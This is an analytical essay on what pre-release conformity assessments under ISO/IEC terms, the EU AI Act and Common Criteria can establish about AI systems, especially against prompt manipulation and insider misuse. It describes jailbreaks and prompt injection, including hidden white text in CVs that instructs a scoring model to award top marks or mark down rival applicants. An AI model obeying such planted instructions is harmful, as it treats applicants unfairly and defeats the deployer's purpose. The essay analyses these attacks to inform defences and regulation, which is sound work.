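# Pre-deployment conformity assessment of AI systems: what it can and cannot cover of prompt manipulation and misuse by authorised users

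## What a conformity assessment checks

A conformity assessment is a procedure that shows whether a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. European law requires one before a manufacturer may sell machinery, medical devices, radio equipment or protective gear. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, extends the practice to high-risk AI systems, which face its strictest rules short of a ban. In the United States, four states passed laws on independent checks of AI in 2026, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). These laws range from a feasibility study in Virginia to an Illinois requirement for yearly outside audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028.

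A check made before release assesses one version of a system under test conditions. After release, some users write prompts to make the system break its rules, and others have valid logins but want to use it for improper purposes. Critics of certification argue that no prior check can deal with either problem. How far they are right depends on what such a check establishes, and the terms used to describe that have narrower meanings than they do in everyday speech.

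### Who checks, and what they check

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines its subject as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation. A conformity assessment therefore does not cover unstated expectations, even reasonable ones.

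An assessor first selects what to examine, then gathers and reviews evidence, decides whether the object meets the requirements, and issues a statement. An audit is part of gathering evidence. The auditor collects relevant information and judges objectively how far the object meets requirements fixed in advance. Certification is a statement issued by an independent body, which ISO also describes as "written assurance". A statement that a provider issues about its own product is called a declaration, even if a consultant whom the provider pays and directs did the checking, because ISO/IEC count such a check as the provider's own.

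*Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) explains that the provider is responsible for the conformity assessment. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Depending on the system, the provider either carries out the assessment itself or goes to a notified body, an organisation that an EU state designates for third-party assessments. The deployer, whoever uses the system professionally under its own authority, becomes involved later.

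Self-assessment can find real faults. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the facial emotion recognition software behind an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression, and assessed it against a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The original data held too little information on race and age to judge whether the system treated groups fairly. They replaced the data and improved the model, and the new version met the criteria. But they examined only reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions, partly for lack of time. Safety and security, where one would look for resistance to manipulation, was among the four they left out. They disclosed this, but a customer who heard only that the system had passed would not know that these dimensions had not been assessed.

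The object of the assessment matters as much as the assessor. A product assessment examines the product itself, or a specimen or design of it, while a management-system assessment examines how an organisation runs its processes. The best-known management-system standard is ISO 9001, which covers quality. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* warns customers that ISO 9001 certification does not mean the product itself has met any standard. The same caution applies to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) allows a product scheme to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid double testing, but the product scheme remains separate.

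Assessors of software knew the limits of testing long before language models arrived, and relied on process checks as well as product checks. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, explains why notified bodies under the old medical device rules expected makers of software devices to submit their whole quality system. Nobody can test software exhaustively, so checks on the finished product gave too little assurance, and the assessors looked instead at how the company developed the software and monitored it after sale.

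### The full form of a certificate

People shorten certificates in conversation to "it's certified". In full, a certificate amounts to this:

*Version V met requirements R under conditions C at time T.*

Each letter matters. Common Criteria, an international scheme that certifies the security of IT products, shows why V does. CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* states that if a product moves from version 1.0 to 1.0.1, the certificate does not apply to the new version, although a procedure exists for extending assurance to changed products.

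Readers most often misunderstand R. In March 2025 the security company Clavister announced that its latest "AI-powered software" had received a Common Criteria certificate. In June Clavister (2025) clarified that the document defining the certificate's scope did not include the AI functions. Both the certificate and the AI functions were genuine, but the certificate did not cover those functions.

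Conditions cover the rest of the test: the methods, the inputs, the users the assessor had in mind, and the tools and data connected to the system. In a draft of the standard behind Common Criteria, ISO/IEC tells buyers that an evaluation is meaningful only in the context of the properties evaluated and the methods used. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding on an AI system to come with a record of its boundary, including permitted and excluded uses, the operating environment, the people affected, and anything the assessor left out.

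That leaves T. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) contrasts a certificate with "a claim with a confidence and a shelf life", and criticises the AI Act for not specifying the confidence at which a claim of conformity must hold, or what fraction of certified systems may turn out unacceptable. The criticism about confidence is fair. The older ISO/IEC vocabulary handles shelf life better than its reputation suggests. It defines surveillance as the systematic repetition of assessment to keep a statement valid, and also defines suspension and withdrawal. The 2020 edition added expiry. The vocabulary also limits what can be confirmed about the future, since verification confirms the truth of claims about what has already happened, while validation confirms only the "plausibility" of a claim for a specific intended use.

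Some gaps in a certificate are omissions that a fuller check would close. Clavister's assessors could in principle have examined the AI functions, and Autischer and colleagues could have tested for security with more time. Such gaps are poor evidence that checking itself has reached a limit.

### Where use departs from the test

Even a complete assessment leaves three places where later use can part company with it.

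A certificate may no longer describe the system in use if the system or its surroundings change, for example when a provider ships an update or a deployer connects an assistant to the company mailbox. Kalkar and colleagues would require a fresh review for each new version of a language model, and would not let a finding pass automatically to a new workplace or group of users. Such changes usually leave a trace, so a law can attach duties to them. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the AI Act as combining a prior assessment, monitoring after release, and a test for "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change large enough to call for a new assessment.

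Even if the system is unchanged, its inputs in use may differ from those in the test. This difference is often unintentional. The emotion recognition system would have been used on faces unlike those in its original data, and a better sample narrowed that gap. A hostile user, however, deliberately looks for inputs that the tests missed. A system that handles 999 in 1,000 ordinary requests correctly may serve ordinary users very well but offer no protection against someone who can find the one it mishandles and send it repeatedly.

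The user's aim may also differ from the one the assessor assumed. For example, a clerk in a benefits office might look up a neighbour's income out of curiosity. The clerk types the same query that a colleague would type to process the neighbour's claim, and the software returns the same correct answer. More testing would not help here, because the version, input and output all match the test and only the clerk's reason is wrong. An assessor can still ask whether the system keeps a log that a supervisor could use.

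### Instructions and data in one channel

Prompt manipulation, the hostile kind of unexpected input, works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any document it has to process as one run of text. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from that text.

Older technologies had the same problem. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the exchange. Engineers then moved the commands to a separate channel, after which whistling made no difference, according to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an outsider types a database command into a web form and the database carries it out. Programmers can now write queries so that the database never interprets the contents of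 the form as a command.

Language models have no such fix, and may never get one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C points out that inside a model there is no "data" and no "instruction", only the next token. Developers can train a model to give their own instructions priority, or mark a document as material to read rather than obey. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't create a true separation between data and instructions inside the model.

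A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model break its rules. Schneier on Security gives the example of someone who tricked a car dealership's chatbot into a sale it should not have made. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score CVs, and a candidate places hidden text in a CV that tells the model to approve it. The candidate has no access to the system, and the recruiter has done nothing wrong. Many writers, including Schneier, use "prompt injection" for both, but the two should be kept apart because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and often the victim in an injection.

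Before release, an assessor can test a system against a list of known attacks, which is useful but limited. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to reword them, and a test built from a fixed list has the same weakness. He advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and restricting what the model can then do. When a model processes material from an outside party, its permissions should drop to that party's level. For example, an assistant should not have access to privileged tools while it reads email from strangers.

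An assessor can inspect a restriction like that in advance, provided ordinary software enforces it rather than the model's own judgement. The restriction applies to every email, including those nobody has thought of yet, so it can limit the consequences of attacks even though no one can list them all. It also makes the assistant less useful, and David C accepts that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is too high for the system.

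### Misuse by people with legitimate access

An authorised user is someone with legitimate access to a system. Misuse by authorised users can mean three different things, and an assessor has more to examine in some than in others.

When an employee has an improper aim, as the benefits clerk did, the employer has granted the access and the request looks routine, so the software may have no reason to refuse it. Most of the controls lie with the deployer, which decides who gets an account, whether users must record a reason for each search, and whether anybody reads the logs. A provider can build the tools for this and an assessor can confirm that they work, but neither can make the deployer's managers check the logs.

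When an account holder asks a consumer service for something harmful, the request often reveals the improper aim, and the model can decline. An assessor can test this by submitting thousands of harmful requests and counting the refusals. It becomes difficult again when the user disguises the purpose, splits the task into harmless-looking pieces, or responds to a refusal with a jailbreak, in which case the misuse is also prompt manipulation.

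An organisation can put a system to a new purpose without deceiving anyone. Kalkar and colleagues note that one model may both draft emails and screen job applicants, and that only the screening may warrant an independent evaluation. If a company buys the model for its correspondence and the personnel department then starts feeding it applications, the assessment did not cover that use, even if every request is polite and every answer fluent. A prior check can at least record which uses it excludes, so that the organisation cannot plausibly believe the certificate covers them.

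### A strong and a weak form of the argument

The strong form of the argument against relying on prior checks is that no assessment before release, however well done, can cover prompt manipulation or misuse by authorised users. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) comes close to this position, arguing that most AI failures happen after deployment, when data shift, incentives change or people repurpose systems, and that "this is why static certification regimes fail for software-based systems".

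That inference is premature. Most bridge failures also happen after the bridge opens, because it carries no traffic before then. The relevant question is how many of the later failures had a cause that was already present and that a competent assessor could have found.

The weak form holds only that a check before release is not enough and that some checking must continue afterwards. Kalkar and colleagues take this view when they warn that point-in-time checks go stale, and ISO/IEC include surveillance in their basic vocabulary. Few people seem to deny it. The danger is that the weak form is too easy to invoke as an excuse. After an incident, a provider whose assessment was careless can plead that no assessment would have been sufficient.

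Much of the disagreement is about what "cover" means. The strong form looks right if covering a misuse means foreseeing the particular prompt or clerk, and for improper aims it is then almost trivially right. But if covering a misuse means limiting the damage a successful attack can do, or making the misuse detectable afterwards, the strong form looks too strong, because tool permissions and logs exist before release and an assessor can examine them. An actual failure is evidence for the strong form only if, at time T, a competent assessor with adequate access could neither have found the weakness nor have required a safeguard that would have contained it.

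## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100 for a particular job. The tool runs on a language model that the company buys from another firm. A retail chain uses the tool to handle 2,000 applications for 40 vacancies. Its recruiters interview the highest-scoring applicants and seldom open the other applications.

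Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The tool is a high-risk AI system because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. A provider can avoid the high-risk rules by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This provider is unlikely to qualify, because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring how well someone suits a job is very likely profiling.

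### The amended text and its dates

The EU amended the Act in 2026, before the high-risk rules had taken effect. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the whole Act with the changes marked, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the text of the amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744.

Sources differ on when the Digital Omnibus on AI was adopted. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026 as the date the Council and the Parliament adopted it. That cannot be right for the Parliament, because a European Parliament record (2026) dates its first-reading position, which matches the final law, to 16 June. The date to cite is 8 July, which appears on the regulation itself and is the date of signature according to EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's law database.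 The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The amendment mainly delayed the rules. Those for Annex III uses, including recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, apply from 2 August 2028. In practice, the duties to monitor a system and report incidents start on the same dates. The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains these duties, but they apply to high-risk systems, and it did postpone the article that defines those systems.

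Under Article 111, a system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, 2 August 2030. If the software company first sells its CV tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, the retailer could use it for years without either company having any of the duties described below. The example therefore assumes that the tool comes out in early 2028.

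### What the provider must foresee and test

The provider first states the tool's intended purpose. Article 3 defines this as the use the provider describes in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material, including the context and conditions of use. Here the provider might write that the tool ranks applications for shop jobs, in English and German, for review by a trained recruiter. Almost everything else in the assessment refers back to this purpose, so the provider has a reason to define it narrowly. But because sales material counts, a provider that advertises hiring without reading any CVs cannot later claim that it intended a recruiter to read them all.

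The other limit is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The definition expressly includes other AI systems. Applicants can now have an AI agent write and submit their applications, and such an agent might fill a CV with phrases aimed at scoring software without telling the applicant. The definition covers such interactions, so the provider of the scoring software has to consider them even though the agent is someone else's software.

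Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the whole life of the system. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks of normal use, evaluate the risks of normal use and of foreseeable misuse, add any risks found by monitoring after release, and adopt countermeasures. The countermeasures step refers only to risks that the provider identified in use for the intended purpose. A later paragraph requires the provider to reduce the risks identified and evaluated under all the steps, as far as technically feasible, which suggests that lawmakers meant to include misuse. A provider could still cite the narrower wording to avoid adopting countermeasures against misuse. Article 9 also excludes any risk that neither better design nor better technical information could reasonably reduce.

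Providers must test a system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have set beforehand and that suit its intended purpose. This partly answers the complaint that *Conformance as a Distribution* makes about confidence, because the provider has to commit to some figure. But the provider chooses that figure, and the Act sets no maximum. One company might decide that hidden instructions may succeed in at most 1% of test CVs, while a competitor might accept 10%. If 100 of the 2,000 applicants hide instructions in their CVs, the competitor's threshold would allow about ten of them to jump to the top of a list for 40 jobs.

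Article 14 also requires the provider to design the tool so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting its output out of habit, overrule a score and stop the tool. The provider can build oversight measures into the tool or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. One stated aim of these measures is to reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse.

### Who carries out the assessment

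For the CV tool, the provider assesses itself. Article 43 sends the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, to a procedure called internal control, and no notified body takes part. Annex VI sets it out in three steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it develops and checks its products, meets Article 17.
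2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that the design process and the monitoring plan match that documentation.

The provider tests the system earlier, under Article 9, and none of these steps is a new test. The documentation must contain dated and signed test logs and reports, and a description of the security measures. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility and affixes the CE mark.

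The Act's definition of conformity assessment covers only the requirements for the system itself, in Articles 8 to 15. The retailer's duties are in Article 26 and fall outside the assessment. A flawless declaration for the CV tool would therefore not show whether the retailer trains its recruiters or reads its logs.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, which are listed in point 1 of Annex III. Their provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise it must go to a notified body under Annex VII. The notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, can demand further tests, and monitors the provider afterwards. Its certificate lasts at most four years, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate. If the system is intended for police,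 immigration or asylum authorities, the notified body's role goes to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules for products on sale.

The emotion recognition software that Autischer and colleagues self-certified falls under point 1. They found that the original data could not support a judgement on fairness. After they replaced the data and improved the model, the new version met the criteria they had applied for reliability and fairness. This shows that a self-assessor willing to look can find a serious fault. But they worked from a Fraunhofer catalogue, which is not a harmonised standard, so a company that wanted to sell such a system under the Act could not rely on the same exercise and would have to go to a notified body. No assessment would permit the company to sell the software for use on employees or pupils, because the Act prohibits emotion recognition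 in workplaces and schools, with few exceptions.

### One standard so far

Standards determine which biometric providers may assess themselves. A harmonised standard would also specify what is required by words the Act leaves open, such as "appropriate" and "resilient".

The Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research lists the shortage of standards among the reasons for postponing the rules. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, EN 18286 on quality management, and the others were still in development. Sources date EN 18286 differently because it passed through several stages. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a policy tracker, records that the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication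 later that month. Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 then cited it in the Official Journal, with effect from 14 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

The provider of the CV tool therefore has an official standard for the first step of internal control but none for the second. EN 18286 is a management-system standard. A company that follows it can show that it has a procedure for testing security, but the standard does not specify how many hidden instructions may succeed. The provider must devise its own solution for that and describe it in detail in the documentation.

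Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications instead if the standards bodies miss their deadline and no citation is likely within a reasonable time. The missed deadlines seem to satisfy the first condition. Whoever writes the rules will in effect decide how much resistance to manipulation a self-assessing provider must show. Outsiders have had trouble following the work, and on 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

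### Two ways to abuse the tool

Two people now put the tool to the test.

An applicant can write in a CV, in white text on a white background, that the candidate is outstanding and should receive the highest score. The model processes this text, but a recruiter looking at the page can't see it. David C warned of this kind of prompt injection, and researchers have run experiments with hidden text in CVs.

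Elsewhere in the same retail chain, a recruiter wants to avoid hiring older people for the shops. The recruiter tells the tool to favour applicants who finished their education after 2015, and it returns a list with almost nobody over 40.

The Act spreads the duties as follows.

| Stage | Hidden instruction in a CV | Recruiter who screens out older people |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The provider assesses the risk (Art. 9), makes the tool resilient (Art. 15) and states the level of security it tested (Art. 13) | The provider evaluates the foreseeable misuse (Art. 9), builds in logs and means of oversight (Arts. 12 and 14) and warns deployers (Art. 13) |
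| In daily use | The retailer monitors the tool and informs the provider where relevant (Art. 26) | The retailer takes measures to ensure use according to the instructions, assigns trained overseers and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months (Art. 26) |
| On discovery | The provider immediately corrects a tool that does not conform (Art. 20) | If this is a serious incident, the retailer immediately informs the provider and then the authority (Art. 26), and the provider reports it within 15 days at most (Art. 73) |

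The table lists no duties for the applicant or the recruiter. The applicant is neither a provider nor a deployer, so the Act does not regulate the applicant's conduct. The recruiter acts under the retailer's authority, and the retailer is responsible for what the recruiter does.

### Whether Article 15(5) reaches the applicant

Article 15(5), the Act's main rule on attacks, requires high-risk systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting the systems' vulnerabilities.

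The applicant is clearly a third party to both companies, but whether they are "unauthorised" is harder to determine. On a narrow reading, the word means someone with no legitimate access, such as a hacker who breaks into the retailer's server. That would exclude the applicant, because the retailer invited people to send CVs. On a broader reading, it means someone with no authority to alter the output. The applicant would then fall within the rule, because being invited to submit a CV does not give them permission to write their own score.

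The broader reading fits the rest of the paragraph better. The paragraph later lists attacks that a provider's technical measures must address where appropriate, including inputs designed to make a model err. People who craft such inputs often send them through a channel that is open to them. If using an open channel made the sender "authorised", the paragraph would not cover many of the people who carry out an attack it lists. The duty does not yet apply, so courts have not had to choose between the readings.

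The provider would not succeed by arguing instead that nobody could have foreseen the trick. The retailer is using the tool for its intended purpose, scoring CVs, so the attack is a known or foreseeable risk of normal use. Official warnings about it also predate the tool's release by two years.

One applicant successfully manipulating the system would still not prove a breach of Article 15, which requires only an appropriate level of security and measures that suit the circumstances and risks. By contrast, the ban on AI-made intimate images, added in 2026, can depend on whether safeguards reliably prevent the misuse. Because models cannot fully separate instructions from data, a reasonable authority would look at what the provider did to contain the problem.

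A CV-screening tool can include several safeguards against instructions that applicants plant in their CVs. Ordinary software can compare the text a person sees on the page with the text that reaches the model, and remove or flag any difference. The tool can score each CV in a separate run, because if it compares 20 CVs in one prompt, an applicant could use a line in one CV to tell the model to mark down the other 19. The tool can also lack the ability to send offers or rejections on its own. An assessor can check all these safeguards before release without guessing what any applicant will write.

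These measures would stop the white text, but not every persuasive phrase in visible text. An applicant could still write in the cover letter that fair assessors always give this profile full marks, but a recruiter who reads the shortlist would see that sentence and could draw conclusions about the applicant. The remaining harm is that someone else unfairly loses a place on the shortlist, which is far less serious than what the same trick could do to an assistant with access to the company's mail. A competent check before release therefore covers most of what matters about hidden CV text, and a provider would have little excuse for releasing a tool that such text could manipulate.

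Under the amendment's new Article 42(3), a system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets certain conditions of that law. A provider could then satisfy the rule on manipulated inputs through an assessment under a general product security law. The first standard for that law appeared only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It is unclear whether these assessments will include hidden instructions in CVs, which an assessor who checks passwords and software updates may never think to try.

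### The recruiter

Article 15(5) does not cover the recruiter. The retailer gave the recruiter an account, so the recruiter is neither unauthorised nor, in any ordinary sense, a third party. No one exploited a vulnerability either, since the tool correctly applied the criterion it was given.

Suppose the provider has trained the model to refuse requests that mention age, and the recruiter writes a jailbreak to get round the refusal. The recruiter is now exploiting a vulnerability, but is still an insider. Article 15(4) requires resilience against errors and faults that arise when people interact with the system. This reads more naturally as a rule about accidents, though it could be stretched to cover a model that gives way under a clever prompt. The Act's technical rules thus deal explicitly with attacks from outside but contain little about attacks by authorised users.

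There is a fairly strong case for holding the provider responsible for foreseeable misuse. People discriminated in hiring before recruitment software existed, so a company that sells a recruitment filter can be expected to anticipate that some users will try to discriminate with it. The company can make the tool refuse an instruction to exclude everyone over 50, and an assessor can test that instruction in several hundred phrasings.

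The graduation year is harder to deal with because some employers use it honestly, for example to fill a trainee programme for recent graduates. The provider could still have the tool warn somebody other than the recruiter when a criterion removes nearly all older applicants. An assessor can check for such a warning but can't find out in advance why a particular recruiter will type a particular year.

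Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination. That requirement addresses a tool that disadvantages older people by itself, but it does not fill this gap, because the recruiter in this case would get the same list even if the data were perfectly balanced.

Human oversight is especially difficult here because the person using the system is the source of the risk. The retailer must assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, but Article 26 does not require them to be independent of those who run the searches, so a small employer may well appoint the recruiter. Recruitment is also not covered by the Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Generally, nobody may act on a match under that rule until two qualified people have separately confirmed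 it.

Article 12's logging rules are also more specific for remote biometric identification than for the CV tool. For biometric identification, they set a minimum list of what the system must record, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. For the CV tool, they require only that the system can record events relevant to risks, substantial modifications and monitoring. A provider could read this as a duty to log only crashes and version changes. Unless the log also shows who set which criterion, a supervisor who suspects the recruiter of misuse has no record to check. This is a weakness in the requirement rather than a limit of prior checking, and a single sentence in a future standard could fix it.

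Discovery may therefore depend on the people the tool turned down. The retailer has to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. Under Article 86, anyone seriously affected by the resulting decision can demand a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. Under Article 85, anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to the market surveillance authority. The 2026 amendment lets a national equality body obtain documents through that authority. If the documents do not settle the matter, the body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. These steps all depend on an applicant suspecting something, and a rejected 52-year-old does not ordinarily see the list.

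Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess how most Annex III systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must describe who is at risk, how oversight will work and what they will do if things go wrong, and send the result to the authority. Unlike the retail chain, a city council buying the CV tool would have to do this assessment, which would give it one more chance to consider the problem beforehand.

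### New versions and new purposes

The declaration of conformity applies to the tool as the provider assessed it. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

Whether a change to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment depends largely on whether the provider planned for it. Suppose the supplier of the underlying language model replaces it after six months, and the new model follows hidden instructions more readily than the old one. If the provider had never considered this possibility, the change looks like a substantial modification. If the provider had documented a plan to switch models twice a year and repeat a fixed set of tests each time, it can argue that it planned the change and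 that no new assessment is due. This could be good practice or a way round the rule, depending on the tests. The provider also needs to know about the switch, and Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and the supplier on the information and technical access the provider needs.

A deployer can change a system's purpose without changing the software, as when a company uses its general writing assistant to rank job applicants. The new use turns the assistant into a high-risk system. Under Article 25 the company then becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, which many personnel departments probably don't know.

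A company that uses a general assistant for recruitment may also find it hard to comply. The original provider must hand over technical documentation, report known limitations and give access for testing, as the 2026 amendment specifies. But these duties don't apply if the provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A supplier of general software has a strong incentive to include this restriction in its terms, and the company would then have to assess a model it knows very little about. The sensible response is to stop using the assistant for recruitment, and lawmakers may have intended that result.

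Article 25 works less well for a system that is already high-risk. If the retailer used the CV tool on its own staff's files to decide whom to dismiss, the purpose would be different and the consequences graver. But the rule on changed purpose covers only systems that were not high-risk before, and the rule on substantial modification requires a change to the system, which the retailer would not have made. The retailer would clearly have breached its duty under Article 26 to follow the instructions for use, but it is much less clear whether it would also have become a provider and so need a new assessment before continuing.

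### Monitoring, incidents and compliant systems that are still dangerous

After release, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as it is in use, to judge whether it still meets the requirements. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider must write it before release. Before the amendment, the Commission was to set a binding template for these plans by February 2026. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that lawmakers replaced the template with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules begin to apply to recruitment.

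Monitoring is better at detecting hidden instructions in CVs than misuse by the recruiter. A provider that compares visible with invisible text can count how many CVs contain concealed passages each month and notice when a new variant spreads. The recruiter's searches do not show up as misuse in performance data, because the tool performed well. Much of the information would also have to come from the retailer, whose managers may not know what happened or may not want to report it.

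Providers must report serious incidents. These include deaths and serious harm to health, but also any incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. EU law forbids age discrimination in recruitment, so the recruiter's shortlist probably qualifies, even if nothing went wrong with the tool. The definition covers an "incident or malfunctioning", which implies that an incident can occur without a malfunction. The applicant who cheated to get an interview is unlikely to have caused a serious incident. After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could obscure the causes.

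A market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the company concerned to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but the authority finds that it still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or certain other public interests, the authority must order measures to remove that risk.

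In 2029, someone might discover a pattern of innocent-looking words that pushes any CV to the top of the list, which no competent tester could have known about in 2028. The provider would have done nothing wrong, but the authority could still require it to repair the tool if the flaw endangered other applicants' right to equal treatment. The authority can also issue orders to deployers. If recruiters in many companies abused the same filter, it could tell the provider to remove the filter or the companies to stop using it. Under the Act, a correct declaration therefore does not rule out later intervention, although the authority needs a reason to start investigating.

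### How far the assessment is episodic

The Act does not rely on the conformity assessment alone. It also requires risk management and security throughout the system's life, and it allows an authority to intervene against a compliant product. These provisions are a reply to the objection, raised in both *AI Deployment Authorisation* and *Conformance as a Distribution*, that a one-off certificate is too static.

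The reply is correct about the law as written but less convincing about who carries it out. For the CV tool, the company that did the assessment also runs the monitoring, decides whether an update was substantial and judges whether an incident needs reporting. No outsider has to examine the tool unless someone complains or an authority makes inquiries. A biometric system under Annex VII gets continuing surveillance and a certificate that expires within four years, while the declaration for the CV tool has no expiry date.

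A new assessment is required only when the system changes. If applicants discover a better way to manipulate the tool, the software has not been modified. The provider must correct the tool if it no longer meets the requirements, but it does not have to repeat the assessment, and the declaration stands. This trigger is poorly suited to a system under attack, because a new trick that every applicant can copy from the internet may matter more than a new button in the menu.

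The criticism of being episodic therefore applies much more to the self-assessed route than to the Act as a whole. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to move recruitment and the other self-assessed uses to notified bodies, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Their record with medical devices justifies only modest expectations. A notified body could test the CV tool against hidden text and would probably catch a careless provider. The only useful step it could take before release against misuse by the recruiter is to require that the log record who set each filter, and the retailer would still have to read the log.

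## Common Criteria: security certificates for software and chips

The AI Act's high-risk rules have yet to take effect, so nobody yet knows how well systems that pass its assessments hold up in use. Common Criteria, by contrast, has certified IT products for more than 25 years. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that 5,394 products had passed certification by November 2023. The scheme publishes its certificates, so researchers can compare them with flaws found later.

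### How an evaluation works

Two documents define what the evaluator will examine. A protection profile sets out security requirements for a category of product, such as firewalls or smartcards. The vendor then writes a security target for its own product, and so drafts most of the terms of its own certificate. The security target specifies the product version, the part to be evaluated, the requirements that part should meet and the assumptions made about its surroundings.

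A licensed laboratory does the testing. Patel (2026), who evaluated network and server products at a US laboratory, describes the work in *SoK*. Evaluators unbox the product, configure it according to the vendor's guide, run the prescribed tests, search for vulnerabilities and keep evidence for every verdict. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work before the vendor gets a certificate, which more than 30 countries recognise. The process takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

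Evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thoroughly the evaluator examined a product. At a higher level, the vendor provides more design evidence and the laboratory does more testing, but the product is not required to have stronger protections. If two firewalls meet the same requirements, one at EAL2 and the other at EAL4, both are supposed to offer the same protection, but the buyer has better grounds for believing that the second does. The US scheme has dropped the levels and checks every product in a category against the same protection profile.

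Vendors have some freedom in drawing the boundary. Patel describes a security target that leaves logins to the customer's company directory, so the laboratory assumes logins are secure and does not test them. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a network camera whose certification report ruled out the possibility of an attacker connecting a malicious device to the local network. The evaluators treated the camera's network connection as trusted, so they probably never tested it. A buyer worried about attacks over the network would learn nothing about them from that certificate.

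### Windows 2000 and its cooperative users

Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, which the company "heavily touted", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). The requirements came from the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which covers general-purpose operating systems. The profile is suited to "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security". It is not meant for places that need protection from determined, hostile and well-funded attackers.

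The profile also assumes that administrators are competent and neither careless nor hostile. Authorised users "are expected to act in a cooperating manner in a benign environment". The profile further assumes that any other computer the system communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security rules. In 2002, many buyers of Windows 2000 had office PCs with internet connections, which did not meet this last assumption.

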